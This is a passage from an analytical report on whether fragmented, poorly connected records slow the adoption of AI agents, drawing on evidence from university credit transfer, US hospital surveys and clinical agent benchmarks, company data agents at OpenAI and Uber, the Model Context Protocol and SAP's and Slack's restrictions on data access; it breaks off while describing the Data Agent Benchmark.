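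An agent that reads documents well could do most of the university's work up to this point. Next, the university has to decide what each course is worth. Staff look for the course in a table of those the university already treats as equivalent to its own. If "Calculus II" isn't there, a member of the mathematics department may have to read the syllabus and decide. The university then determines whether the course meets a requirement of the engineering degree or counts only as an elective. It could accept all 60 of Maya's credits and still make her take four more courses, because 12 of them don't count towards her degree requirements.

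If 16 of Maya's 20 courses are in the table, an agent can process those immediately, but she may still be unable to choose her classes until a professor has looked at the other four.

In *Students Need More Information to Help Reduce Challenges in Transferring College Credits* (2017), GAO estimated that students who transferred between 2004 and 2009 lost an average of 43% of their credits. Those who moved between public institutions lost 37%, while those who went from a for-profit college to a public one lost 94%. Differences in accreditation, and in which colleges had agreements with each other, are a more plausible explanation for this gap than differences in how easy the transcripts were to read. The figures are old, but they suggest that cleaner data alone would recover only a small part of the lost credit.

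AI could still help judge whether courses are equivalent. In *Data-Assistive Course-to-Course Articulation Using Machine Translation* (2019), Zachary Pardos, Hung Chau and Haocheng Zhao used course descriptions and students' enrolment histories to suggest matches between two institutions. This could shorten the search, but a department that doubts the quality of the other college's teaching can refuse the credit.

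The transfer is much simpler when a child changes schools in England. Each pupil in a state school has a unique number, records use a common file format, and the old school normally has to send the record within 15 school days. The new school also doesn't have to decide whether last year's lessons were good enough to count.

### What agents have done in education

The best evidence on AI in admissions comes from a randomised trial of a chatbot that predates today's agents. Lindsay Page and Hunter Gehlbach tested it at Georgia State University, in *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College* (2017). The chatbot texted new students about the tasks each of them still had to complete, such as applying for financial aid, and answered their questions. Among students who had committed to the university, those offered the chatbot were 3.3 percentage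 points more likely to enrol on time.

The chatbot was useful partly because connected records showed which tasks each student had left. But it did not have to change official records or decide whom to admit, and students did the paperwork themselves. The trial compared the chatbot with the university's usual support, so its results can't separate the effect of the data connection from the effect of simply reminding people.

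There is little evidence on agents that evaluate credits, change enrolments or advise students on their degrees. Suppliers offer products for all of these jobs but seldom publish error rates or comparisons with human staff. A university could test an agent by having it process last year's transfers and comparing the results with staff decisions, including those that students successfully appealed.

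A vendor's finances can be a greater risk to a school's AI project than the school's data. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to give families information such as grades and attendance in one place, under a contract worth up to about $6 million. Three months later AllHere, the small company that had built it, put most of its staff on leave because of financial trouble, and the district switched the chatbot off.

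### How data compares with the other obstacles

How much data matters depends on what the agent does. GOV.UK Chat could launch without access to citizens' records, but Diia.AI can issue a new kind of certificate only after someone connects the register that supports it. For an agent that stops pensions or awards credits, the first obstacle is probably getting the authority to decide, since public bodies are reluctant to let software make such decisions even when the records are good. Data would become the main constraint only after public bodies agreed to let the agent decide.

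Making an old system's data available to an agent takes skilled staff, who have to document the system's codes and build the connection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that half of the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, compared with 22% in 2019. Technical architects, who plan how systems fit together, earn about £30,000 a year less in the civil service than in private companies. Departments fill the gaps with contractors, who cost three times as much as civil servants on average and take their knowledge of the systems with them when they leave.

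Procurement can fragment data. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share some of an AI model's mapping results with other federal and state bodies because it hadn't obtained the necessary rights when it signed the contract. Other agencies may well repeat the error. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies and found that none of the four systematically recorded what it had learned.

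Many projects would also struggle to get funding even if the records were perfect. The British Treasury wants a clear comparison of costs and benefits, but only 8% of government AI projects showed measurable benefits and 16% had forecast their costs. In some cases, the law limits what an agent can do. Registering a death in Britain typically requires an in-person visit, so an agent could take over the Jackson family's paperwork only after that appointment.

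The evidence that public distrust holds agents back is weaker. In the National Audit Office's survey, 67% of bodies said central support in building trust in AI was very important, and by January 2025 the government had published only 33 entries in its public register of algorithmic tools. Officials are worried about trust, but neither figure shows that public distrust has delayed an agent. A serious mistake could change that quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Public Accounts Committee that people might withdraw consent for the use of their data if government expanded AI without keeping their confidence. If they did, agents would lose access to records they could previously read.

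## Do poorly connected records hold AI back in hospitals?

American hospitals are the closest thing to a test of whether fragmented data holds AI back, because researchers regularly measure both their records software and their use of AI. AI has spread quickly through hospitals even though many still exchange records poorly. Most of this AI works inside one hospital's own electronic health record (EHR) or needs very little of the record. Agents that read a whole chart and then order tests or drugs are much less established, and they often make mistakes in benchmark tests even when the record is clean.

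### Why do Epic's customers use more AI?

The survey that tracks record exchange between hospitals also covers AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or missing an appointment. Some types of hospital used it far more than others.

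| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Customers of the leading EHR supplier, Epic | 90% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 50% |
| Members of a hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Large | 96% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% |

Epic's customers were 40 percentage points ahead, and integration could be the reason. A hospital that keeps its laboratory, pharmacy and ward records in one Epic database can switch on Epic's sepsis model without building any connections. Bundling could also explain the gap. *A problem of Epic proportion*, a critical commentary by Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026), describes an integrated platform from which customers commonly take several modules, which can make outside products more expensive and complicated to adopt. Or Epic's customers may be larger and richer, and so better able to pay for AI and the staff to run it.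 Of these explanations, only integration would mean that connected records help.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) adjusts for differences between hospitals when comparing their adoption of generative AI. In 2024, 76% of Epic's hospital customers had generative AI in their EHR or planned to within a year, compared with 38% of customers of Oracle, a rival supplier. Adjusting for size, ownership, finances, experience with predictive AI and other characteristics cut the gap from about 38 percentage points to 22, so differences between the hospitals seem to account for roughly two-fifths of it. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because it includes whether a hospital already used its EHR supplier's predictive AI, which may itself be a result of choosing Epic.

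In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey. After adjusting for size, system membership, ownership, profit margins and other factors, they found that Epic's customers were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 20 points more likely to use generative AI.

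Epic's lead is almost the same for predictive AI as for generative AI. If better-connected data explained the lead, it would probably be larger for predictive AI, which relies on detailed, structured records more often than generative AI does. Among hospitals that used generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely to get some of it from their EHR supplier, but no less likely to use an outside company's. This looks more like a supplier selling AI to its existing customers than an advantage in data, although generative AI inside the EHR can benefit from integration too.

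Belonging to a hospital system matters about as much as the EHR supplier. Richwine and colleagues found that it added 24 points for predictive AI and 16 for generative AI. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) found larger gaps of 31 to 40 points in the same survey, but it counted only hospitals that used AI both inside and outside the EHR, and it did not adjust for the EHR supplier. Chen and Yan suggest that systems benefit from shared staff, infrastructure and purchasing.

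None of these studies measures how well each hospital exchanges records, so they test the effect of fragmented data only indirectly. Hospitals answer questions about exchanging records in the same survey, so researchers could compare hospitals of similar size and wealth that use the same supplier but differ in how well they exchange records.

### Why AI note-taking spread so quickly

Ambient documentation software drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used it, making it the most widely used kind of AI in the survey.

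Software that drafts a medical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient can work with very little from other systems. The doctor opens the patient's chart before recording, so the software doesn't have to work out whose record it is. It transcribes the conversation, picks out the medical content and drafts a note. The doctor corrects and signs the note, which goes into a text field in the chart. No other hospital has to send anything, and nobody has to match patients or agree on codes. But a note based only on the conversation leaves out anything that nobody mentioned, such as a drug that another hospital prescribed and the patient forgot.

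Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used some generative AI in 2025, "more than double" the 2024 rate. But the 2024 figure, 31.5%, covered only AI built into the EHR, and the comparable figure for 2025 is 61%. Use still almost doubled in a year, much faster than record exchange between hospitals has grown. (Predictive AI built into the EHR seems to have fallen from 71% to 57%. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, so these figures aren't comparable.)

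Richwine and colleagues also report the share of hospitals using AI for particular tasks. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what each task requires.

| Task | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | Main information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from a visit | 73% | The conversation |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | Structured data in the hospital's own EHR |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | The hospital's own notes |
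| Summarising a chart for the next nurse | 33% | The hospital's own chart |
| Drafting requests for insurers' approval | 30% | The chart and the insurer's rules |
| Summarising a chart when a patient arrives from elsewhere | 26% | The chart and, ideally, outside records |

The tasks at the bottom of the table depend more on other organisations, which is what we would expect if fragmented data slowed AI. But the two kinds of summary are only seven points apart, and one needs outside records far more than the other. Hospitals may also prefer note-taking because the doctor was in the room and can spot mistakes, or because the products are better.

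Hospitals with the same records software can differ widely in their use of AI. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of Epic's hospital customers had installed ambient documentation or were installing it in June 2025. They counted every hospital in an adopting system as an adopter, so the true figure may be lower. After adjustment, the rate was 70% at non-profit hospitals and 29% at for-profit ones. That gap is about as large as the unadjusted gap in predictive AI use between Epic's customers and other hospitals. Hospitals with high workloads and healthy margins also adopted ambient documentation more often.

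Small, mostly remote hospitals provide some evidence that data matters. Richwine and colleagues found that "critical access" hospitals, a federal category for hospitals with fewer than 25 beds, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjustment. They found no clear difference for generative AI. They suggest this is because generative AI depends less on well-structured, interoperable data and because hospitals see its administrative uses as less risky.

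### Can outside companies get access to the records?

An EHR supplier's own AI runs inside software that the hospital already uses, so it can read the records directly and show its answer on the screen where the doctor is working. An outside company has to negotiate that access. The hospital reviews the product's security and signs a contract, the company connects to the EHR through an API or another interface, and somebody checks that the product interprets the data correctly. To change a record, the product also needs a connection that accepts changes. An update to the EHR can later break these connections or change what the data means.

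*Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (Strawley and Barker, 2026) reports figures on how hospitals connected their EHRs to outside technology in 2024. The figures cover all such technology, including devices that monitor patients at home, not just AI.

| Data flow | By any method | Through a standards-based API |
|---|---|---|
| EHR to outside technology, clinical | 83% | 39% |
| Outside technology to EHR, clinical | 91% | 52% |
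| EHR to outside technology, administrative | 86% | 32% |
| Outside technology to EHR, administrative | 87% | 35% |

Outside companies get data from most hospitals, but more often through a supplier's proprietary API or an older interface than through a standard one. A company that connects to Epic's proprietary API must therefore build another connection for Oracle's, and each supplier has some control over the terms. For a large company this is mainly an added cost, but it could keep a small one out of the market. Access is also worse at independent hospitals, where AI is already less common. Only 67% of them provided clinical data to outside technology, compared with 90% of hospitals in health systems.

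The difficulty of connecting AI to patient records seems to influence whose AI a hospital uses. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% used their EHR supplier's and 52% used an outside company's, according to Chang and colleagues. For generative AI in 2025, 61% used their EHR supplier's and 85% used an outside company's. Among hospitals that drafted messages to patients with AI, 77% relied solely on their EHR supplier, while 83% of those with chatbots for patients relied solely on other sources. Messages to patients are part of daily work in the EHR, but a chatbot that gives directions and opening hours hardly needs access to it.

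Hospital technology leaders say they are less willing to wait for their EHR suppliers to develop AI features. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026) reports a survey of more than 60 senior technology leaders by Qventus, a company that sells AI to hospitals. In it, 74% called reliance on the EHR supplier an obstacle to their AI strategy. When asked whether they would wait 18 months for the supplier's version of an AI feature or buy an outside product that would be ready in three months with a guaranteed return, only 22% said they would wait, down from 52% a year earlier, while 40% would buy and 38% said it depended. Real products seldom come with a guaranteed return, and Qventus would benefit if hospitals stopped waiting. In the same survey, 66% said that limited IT staff made it hard to manage multiple AI suppliers.

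### How well do agents work with medical records?

Several benchmarks test agents on medical records, and the first three described here use FHIR, the main standard for health record APIs. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of short tasks, such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering a supplement if it is low. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about individual patients' histories. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is adapted from real cases in which family doctors consulted specialists, and its tasks take an average of 27 calls to software tools.

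Two other benchmarks cover different work. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on handling insurance approvals and coordinating patients' care, with a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) combines structured records with free text and medical scans.

| Benchmark | Size | Does the agent change records? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 300 tasks | It sends changes, but nothing carries them out | 70% at launch, later 98% |
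| FHIR-AgentBench | 2,931 questions | No | 50% |
| PhysicianBench | 100 tasks | Yes | 46% |
| CHI-Bench | 75 cases | Yes, in a simulated workflow | 28% |
| HealthAgentBench | A suite of clinical tasks | Depends on the task | 57% |

(The scores for PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench are pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent gets right on a single attempt, averaged over trials.)

Scores on MedAgentBench rose partly because of better tools and instructions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that the model GPT-4.1 scored 91% with a redesigned set-up, and *Medmarks* (2026) reports 98% once the agent also had a memory. But when an agent places an order in this benchmark, the software only checks that the request is readable before reporting success. Graders check the order's contents afterwards, so the agent never has to deal with a real system rejecting the order.

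FHIR-AgentBench shows why a record in a standard format can still be hard to use. The average patient's record is about 3 million tokens long, tokens being the small pieces of text that a model processes, so the agent has to find the relevant entries instead of reading everything. About 24% of the questions have no matching data, and the agent has to recognise this. The 50% score is from a 2025 model, o4-mini, which could work with only 32,000 tokens at a time, so current models would probably do better.

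PhysicianBench largely removes the problem of fragmented data, so poor connections between hospitals can't explain agents' failures on it. Each agent gets one patient's record on a single server, with standard medical codes and permission to place orders. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed only 46% of tasks on a single attempt and succeeded on all three attempts for only 28%.

Across the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and only 12% involved finding data. There may have been more checkpoints for reasoning, so these shares don't show that reasoning was harder. The two leading models rarely reached a wrong conclusion, but more often left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan. Another common mistake was to describe the right order in the note but never place it. A doctor who read only the note might assume that the patient was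 getting a drug that was never ordered.

An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and each task has 6.7 checkpoints on average. If checkpoints were equally difficult and independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7). An agent that scores 46% could therefore be useful to a doctor who checks its work, although checking takes time.

CHI-Bench's scores also depend on the grader. The best agent completed 28% of cases when graded by one AI model and about 22% when graded by another. That agent used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Claude Opus 5.5, which leads HealthAgentBench but completed only 57% of its tasks. Thorough checks of data quality were still among the hardest tasks, which matters for hospitals with messy records because an agent there would need to notice wrong entries.

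Agents also have to work with people who leave out information. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) combines FHIR records with vague requests from doctors and ambiguous answers from patients. Even the strongest models were far from reliable, and the paper identifies interaction and coordination as the main bottlenecks.

### What AI does in live care, billing and insurance

There is much less evidence about agents in everyday hospital work. The 2025 survey covered AI tools for billing codes and for prior authorisations, which are requests for an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. It didn't count agents separately, so a program that suggests a code for a clerk to approve counts the same as an agent that completes and submits the whole claim.

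In live care, hospitals commonly use AI tools to draft notes and messages or to warn staff about a patient's risk. These tools can be useful without authority to prescribe. Few hospitals seem to have gone much further and measured the results. In the Qventus survey, 42% of leaders said they were actively deploying AI across several uses, but only 4% had scaled it up with measurable outcomes.

Billing is fairly easy for an agent to start with because the hospital already holds the notes and decides which codes to submit. Prior authorisation depends more on other organisations. Suppose a surgeon wants to scan a patient's knee and the insurer first requires evidence that physiotherapy has failed. Someone has to find the insurer's rule, collect the evidence, submit the request, answer any questions and record the decision. AI can draft the request from the hospital's chart, but the physiotherapy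 records may be at a clinic that uses different software.

Strawley and Barker report that hospitals mostly exchange prior authorisation data by non-standard methods, which require manual work and limit automation. In 2025, federal regulators adopted criteria for EHR software to send these requests and receive insurers' decisions through standard APIs, alongside matching requirements for health plans. With such software, an agent could submit the surgeon's request without retyping it on the insurer's website, but it would still need the physiotherapist's notes.

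## Why do AI agents spread faster in some company departments than in others?

Software engineers already hand agents much of their work, while agents in finance, customer service and supply chain seem to do far less. Software teams keep their work in a form that suits agents unusually well, but this may explain only part of the difference, because AI companies have also trained their models most intensively on code.

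### How much each department uses agents

AI companies' own logs give the most direct comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the tool calls that agents made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a search. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most, and Anthropic didn't single out supply chain as a use.

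These shares exaggerate software's lead if coding jobs take more calls than other jobs. Suppose software has 50% of the calls and customer service has 4%, a ratio of more than 12 to 1. If a coding job takes 40 calls and a refund takes four, agents complete only about 1.25 times as many coding jobs as refunds. Claude is also popular with programmers, so a competitor's logs might show a different mix.

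The gap looks smaller in surveys that count organisations rather than calls. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, no more than 10% of organisations said they were scaling up agents in any one business function, and IT and knowledge management were the most common functions. But McKinsey ran the survey in mid-2025, and use has grown quickly since. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that weekly agent requests at Uber rose 9.4-fold between February and August 2026. Uber didn't break that figure down by department. Eurostat asks firms what they use AI for, but it doesn't count agents separately.

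The table combines Anthropic's figures with a rough judgement of the conditions in each department.

| Department | Share of agents' tool calls | Where the records are | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly half | One store of code with its full history | Restore the earlier version |
| Customer service | A few percent at most | Orders, payments, past messages, company policies | Easy for a wrong answer, harder for a refund |
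| Finance | A few percent at most | The ledger, plus invoices, bank and tax records | A correcting entry, unless money has left |
| Supply chain | Not singled out | The company's systems and those of suppliers and carriers | Often impossible once goods have shipped |

Customer service may be further ahead than its share of calls suggests. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Many customers ask the same few questions, and the company already has records of the orders and payments they ask about. But in 2025, Klarna's chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again.

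For finance and supply chain, companies have published more about the agents for sale than about their use. The ERP supplier SAP announced 224 agents and 51 assistants in May 2026. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes most of them as a mix of finished products, early versions and previews.

### Why software suits agents

The most extreme figure for software comes from Anthropic, which reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's account of the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A company can face legal action over false statements in a filing, which makes these numbers more trustworthy than most survey answers. However, they measure the quantity of code rather than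 its value, and a company that makes coding agents is not a typical user of them.

A small repair shows why programming suits agents. Suppose a company's billing program rounds some invoices wrongly. A coding agent copies the repository, which holds the program's code and a record of every past change. It finds the rounding rule, edits its copy and runs the program's tests, which compare the results for known inputs with the correct ones. If a test fails, the agent tries again. Once the tests pass, it proposes the change, and an engineer reads the few altered lines before accepting them. If the repair causes trouble a week later, the engineer can restore the earlier version.

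Suppose the agent has to correct the 300 invoices the program has already sent. It needs the invoices, the customers' payments and the tax records, which may be in three different systems. No test can reveal that a salesperson promised one customer a discount by telephone. The company can cancel an invoice, but the customer may already have paid it and recorded the amount in its own accounts.

Companies can also give a coding agent write access fairly safely, because it changes a copy of the program rather than the version customers are using. A finance department could get some of the same protection by letting an agent prepare entries in a draft ledger. This would be harder in a supply chain department, since a practice order doesn't show whether the supplier would have delivered.

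Software teams at OpenAI have gone further by removing people from some of these steps. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, based on a 2026 interview with Emma Tang, the company's head of data platform engineering, describes an agent that tests changes to open-source software, diagnoses failures and releases the result. It had run for three to four months without human involvement or an incident. But some software errors do immediate damage, and Tang also described a bad program that brought down a shared group of computers. Its author could not explain it because AI had written the code.

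### Could training explain the difference instead?

Models may simply be better at code than at other departments' work. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and AI developers can automatically reward a model during training when its program passes the tests. This explanation overlaps with the one that code is easier to check, because companies can use the same kinds of tests to check an agent's work.

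A company could test whether the model's training or a department's working conditions better explain the difference by comparing software teams that use the same model. Some teams have well-tested code in one repository, while others have old code, few tests and restricted access. If agents spread equally fast in both kinds of team, training would be the better explanation. The company could also give its accountants a draft ledger, automatic checks and an easy way to undo entries, without changing the model. A large rise in agent use would then suggest that conditions matter. A rise that came only after a model got better at accounting, with the records unchanged, would support the training explanation.

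Agents that answer questions about company data provide some evidence that skill at code isn't enough when the meaning of the data is recorded elsewhere. These agents write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which models know well. Yet ByteByteGo reports that the hardest part of data analysis at OpenAI is finding the right tables and understanding what they mean. A coding agent can treat the repository as its source of truth, but a data agent may need information from anywhere in the company. OpenAI hasn't compared the same agent on well-kept and badly kept records, though, so its experience doesn't show how much of software departments' lead in adopting agents comes from better conditions.

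### What OpenAI and Uber built around the model

OpenAI's data platform held 70,000 datasets in January 2026, when *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) described the company's internal agent. By May, the platform held 90,000. Many tables look almost the same. For example, two might both list users, but only one includes people who were not logged in. An agent that picks the wrong table can return the wrong number even if its query has no errors.

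When an employee asks a question, the software searches a collection of table descriptions for the closest matches. It gives the matches to the model, along with relevant documents and saved corrections. The model writes a query, runs it and inspects the result. If the result has no rows, for instance, the agent looks for a mistake and tries again. The model gets its information from six sources.

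| Source | What it adds | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Schemas, links between tables and past queries | Software that collects them |
| Human descriptions | Business meaning and known faults | Staff who know the data |
| The code behind each table | What the table includes, how it is calculated and how fresh it is | OpenAI's coding agent, Codex |
| Company documents | Product launches, code names, definitions of key measures | Staff, in their ordinary work |
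| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations | Users and the agent |
| Live queries | The table's current contents | The agent |

Memory can make an agent much faster. In one example, an agent with memory answered a question in less than a minute and a half, while the same agent without it was still working after more than 22 minutes. Company documents help agents interpret data. When an employee asked why use of one feature had fallen in December, the agent traced the apparent fall to a fault in how the company recorded usage. An agent with only the numbers might have reported a loss of customers.

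Codex reads the code behind each table and writes some of the documentation that staff would otherwise have to write. People still have to supply what the code doesn't contain. ByteByteGo says Codex takes five to ten minutes to read the code for each table, so one pass over all 90,000 tables would take 7,500 to 15,000 hours of agent time. This is practical because Codex works on many tables at once.

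OpenAI's team originally connected the agent to about 40 tools, many of which did similar jobs, and it often chose the wrong one. Cutting the number to about 13 fixed this. Copying every past query also didn't work, because most were one-off experiments, so the team gave priority to queries behind heavily used dashboards.

The agent can query only tables that the person asking can already open. To check accuracy, engineers write a correct query for each of a set of important questions and compare the results with the agent's. Xu and colleagues do not report the scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent is right.

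Uber had many of the same problems earlier, with weaker models. *QueryGPT* (Johnson, Busch and Khune, 2024) describes a tool that turned employees' questions into SQL. The first version used seven important tables and 20 sample queries, and its accuracy fell as the team added more. Uber then divided the material into subject areas, such as advertising and trips. One model chose the area, and another proposed tables, which the employee could confirm or replace. Some tables had more than 200 columns, so a third model removed the irrelevant ones.

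QueryGPT still sometimes used tables or columns that didn't exist. It might also search for trips marked "Finished" when the label in Uber's database was "Completed". The query would run without an error but return no trips, and an employee might conclude that there had been none.

Uber's whole data platform handled more than 1.2 million queries a month, a total that Ma and colleagues mistakenly attribute to QueryGPT alone. QueryGPT had about 300 daily users during its limited release, and about 78% of them said it had saved them time. Each user would have had to run more than 130 queries a day to produce 1.2 million in a 30-day month.

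Uber first simplified the data for its finance agent, Finch. According to Uber's *Unlocking Financial Insights with Finch*, the agent relies on selected tables that each combine commonly used financial and operational figures, and on a layer that describes what the data means. Finch therefore rarely needs to match records across tables. But Uber has to keep these tables up to date, and an unanticipated question may need data they don't contain.

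VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* concludes that companies need better data more than better models. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this. Its data was already unusually orderly, because code in a single repository produces every table and data teams remove duplicate or unclear columns. The agent therefore never had to handle systems like an old manufacturer's. But coding agents can also reduce the effort that data work takes. Codex helped OpenAI move 90,000 tables to another cloud provider in about two months, while engineers built a separate system to track which copy was authoritative.

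### What does the Model Context Protocol connect?

OpenAI's employees can reach the data agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before such a standard, a company with five AI products and 20 business systems might have needed 100 separate connections (5 × 20). If every product and system supports MCP, the company needs 25 pieces of software (5 + 20).

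The owner of a system sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the actions available to an agent. Each action has a name, a description and required inputs. For example, "find invoice" might require an invoice number. The agent's software fetches the list, the model chooses an action and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the action and returns the result. The server often relies on an existing API, so MCP usually gives agents a common way to use APIs rather than replacing them.

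MCP doesn't make two systems define data the same way. For example, a finance server and a sales server might both offer "get customer balance", but finance counts only unpaid invoices while sales also includes unbilled orders. An agent can use both tools correctly and get two different answers. The tool descriptions could explain the difference if someone who understands it writes them. MCP also doesn't correct errors in the underlying data, such as an invoice that a clerk entered incorrectly.

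The protocol can transmit proof of an agent's permission, but the system's owner still decides whether to grant that permission. Software suppliers also influence that decision, even when their customers own the records.

### How suppliers restrict access to business data

Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its API terms in May 2025 to bar outside companies from copying messages in bulk and from using data obtained through the API to train large language models. It also limited commercial apps that it had not approved for its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's message history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages.

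Slack said the changes would protect customers' data, but they also made business harder for companies such as Glean, whose search products compete with Salesforce's. Slack kept higher limits for apps that customers build, and it offered outside companies a way to search messages without storing them. A customer with good engineers could therefore still build an agent that reads its message history, but a customer that wanted to buy one had fewer options.

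The dispute over SAP's data began before most companies had agents. Celonis sells process mining software, which uses records in business systems to reconstruct how orders and invoices move through a company. Celonis needs a lot of data from SAP's systems, and SAP sells a competing product, Signavio. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in federal court in California, accusing it of using its control over customers' ERP systems to shut out competitors, partly by making it expensive to extract data with outside tools.

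SAP then extended its restrictions to AI agents with a policy of April 27, 2026, which allows outside agents to use its APIs only through routes that SAP endorses. The restriction covers AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", as quoted in *SAP API Policy 2026*, and almost any useful agent fits that description. Large-scale data extraction must also use an endorsed route. A company that builds its own interface inside SAP's system may keep it but can't use it to get around these rules.

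SAP (2026) defends the policy mainly on security and reliability grounds. It says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and produces sudden bursts that its APIs were not built to handle. It also warns of "shadow agents" that bypass a company's security checks and attacks on the software that connects agents to business systems. These are real risks, particularly when an agent can pay a supplier. But SAP could limit the number of requests without asking who made the agent, and an independent gateway could check identities and keep logs.

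SAP also makes a commercial argument in an article it sponsored in VentureBeat. It distinguishes a customer's transactions from the definitions and relationships that SAP developed to organise them, and argues that an agent that follows an order from sale to ledger is learning SAP's own design. OpenAI found that its agent became more reliable when it could read the code that gives each table its meaning. If SAP withholds the equivalent information, a customer's agent can misunderstand transactions even when it has full access to them.

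SAP's customers and analysts have objected to the uncertainty as well as the restrictions. *New SAP API Policy*, a statement by the German-speaking SAP user group DSAG, calls for clearer contract terms. Forrester complained in May that SAP had set no threshold for "large-scale" extraction and published no prices for 2027, although some of SAP's agent tools were free until the end of 2026. It advised companies to get written assurances before signing long contracts for outside agents that depend on SAP data, including Celonis's. According to E3 Magazine, SAP has told DSAG there will be a fair-use model, but the details were unclear.

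Forrester describes SAP as closing its system, while SAP says customers can use any company's AI platform. Both can be true because SAP lets outside agents in but controls how they connect and can charge for the connection. As with EHR suppliers' proprietary APIs, the cost burdens small AI companies most.

### Where the SAP dispute stands in late 2026

Regulators have not forced SAP to change course. Germany's competition authority closed a preliminary inquiry on July 30, 2026 after finding no evidence that SAP was unlawfully restricting competitors' access to customers' data, but said it would keep watching the market (Crofts, 2026, *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms*). SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* emphasises that customers have enough permitted ways to extract data and can license process mining without Signavio. The decision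 doesn't settle Celonis's American lawsuit. It also mainly concerns getting data out of SAP, whereas an agent that approves invoices needs to make changes inside it.

The technical restrictions are taking effect in stages. On June 9, SAP began shipping a security patch that blocks outside tools from using one internal interface to copy data in bulk. Customers that rely on the interface can postpone the block until December 31, 2026.

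SAP has widened access to its approved routes. Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, reports that SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said at the end of October that its agent gateway provided full interoperability with other companies' agents. SAP also helps to write the common standards. Fempel (2026), in *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation*, says the company joined the foundation that now oversees MCP within days of the foundation's launch in December 2025.

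Some agents may not need SAP's APIs. Salesforce recently demonstrated one that entered new suppliers in an SAP system through the ordinary user interface, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026). Salesforce argued that this did not break SAP's policy because the agent had not called the protected interfaces directly. Experts disagreed about whether it clearly breached the spirit of the policy or was a grey area. A company that copied the method would not have to wait for an API, but its agent could become unusable if SAP changed the screens or the contract.

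## Can today's models work with messy, scattered records?

Models from 2026 can usually match records when two systems write the same identifier differently but consistently. They fail far more often when errors vary from row to row, or when only the staff know what a field means. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, because companies rarely let outsiders publish their databases. Scores have risen so quickly that a result from spring can be out of date by autumn.

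### How the Data Agent Benchmark works

Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies, in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, business software and healthcare, and found that they shared four difficulties. The data needed to answer one question is spread across several database systems. Identifiers for the same thing don't match. Part of the answer is in free text. Some questions also require knowledge that isn't in the data, such as how a company defines a deal "at risk".

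The researchers built the Data Agent Benchmark around these difficulties. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets stored in four database systems, and every question requires at least two databases. Of the questions, 73% involve mismatched identifiers, 84% involve free text and 62% require specialist knowledge.

Since the companies' own data was confidential, the researchers took public datasets and damaged them on purpose. In records of American government contracts, for example, they did three things:

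- They put a different prefix in front of each value, such as "FY2023_" or "DOD-".
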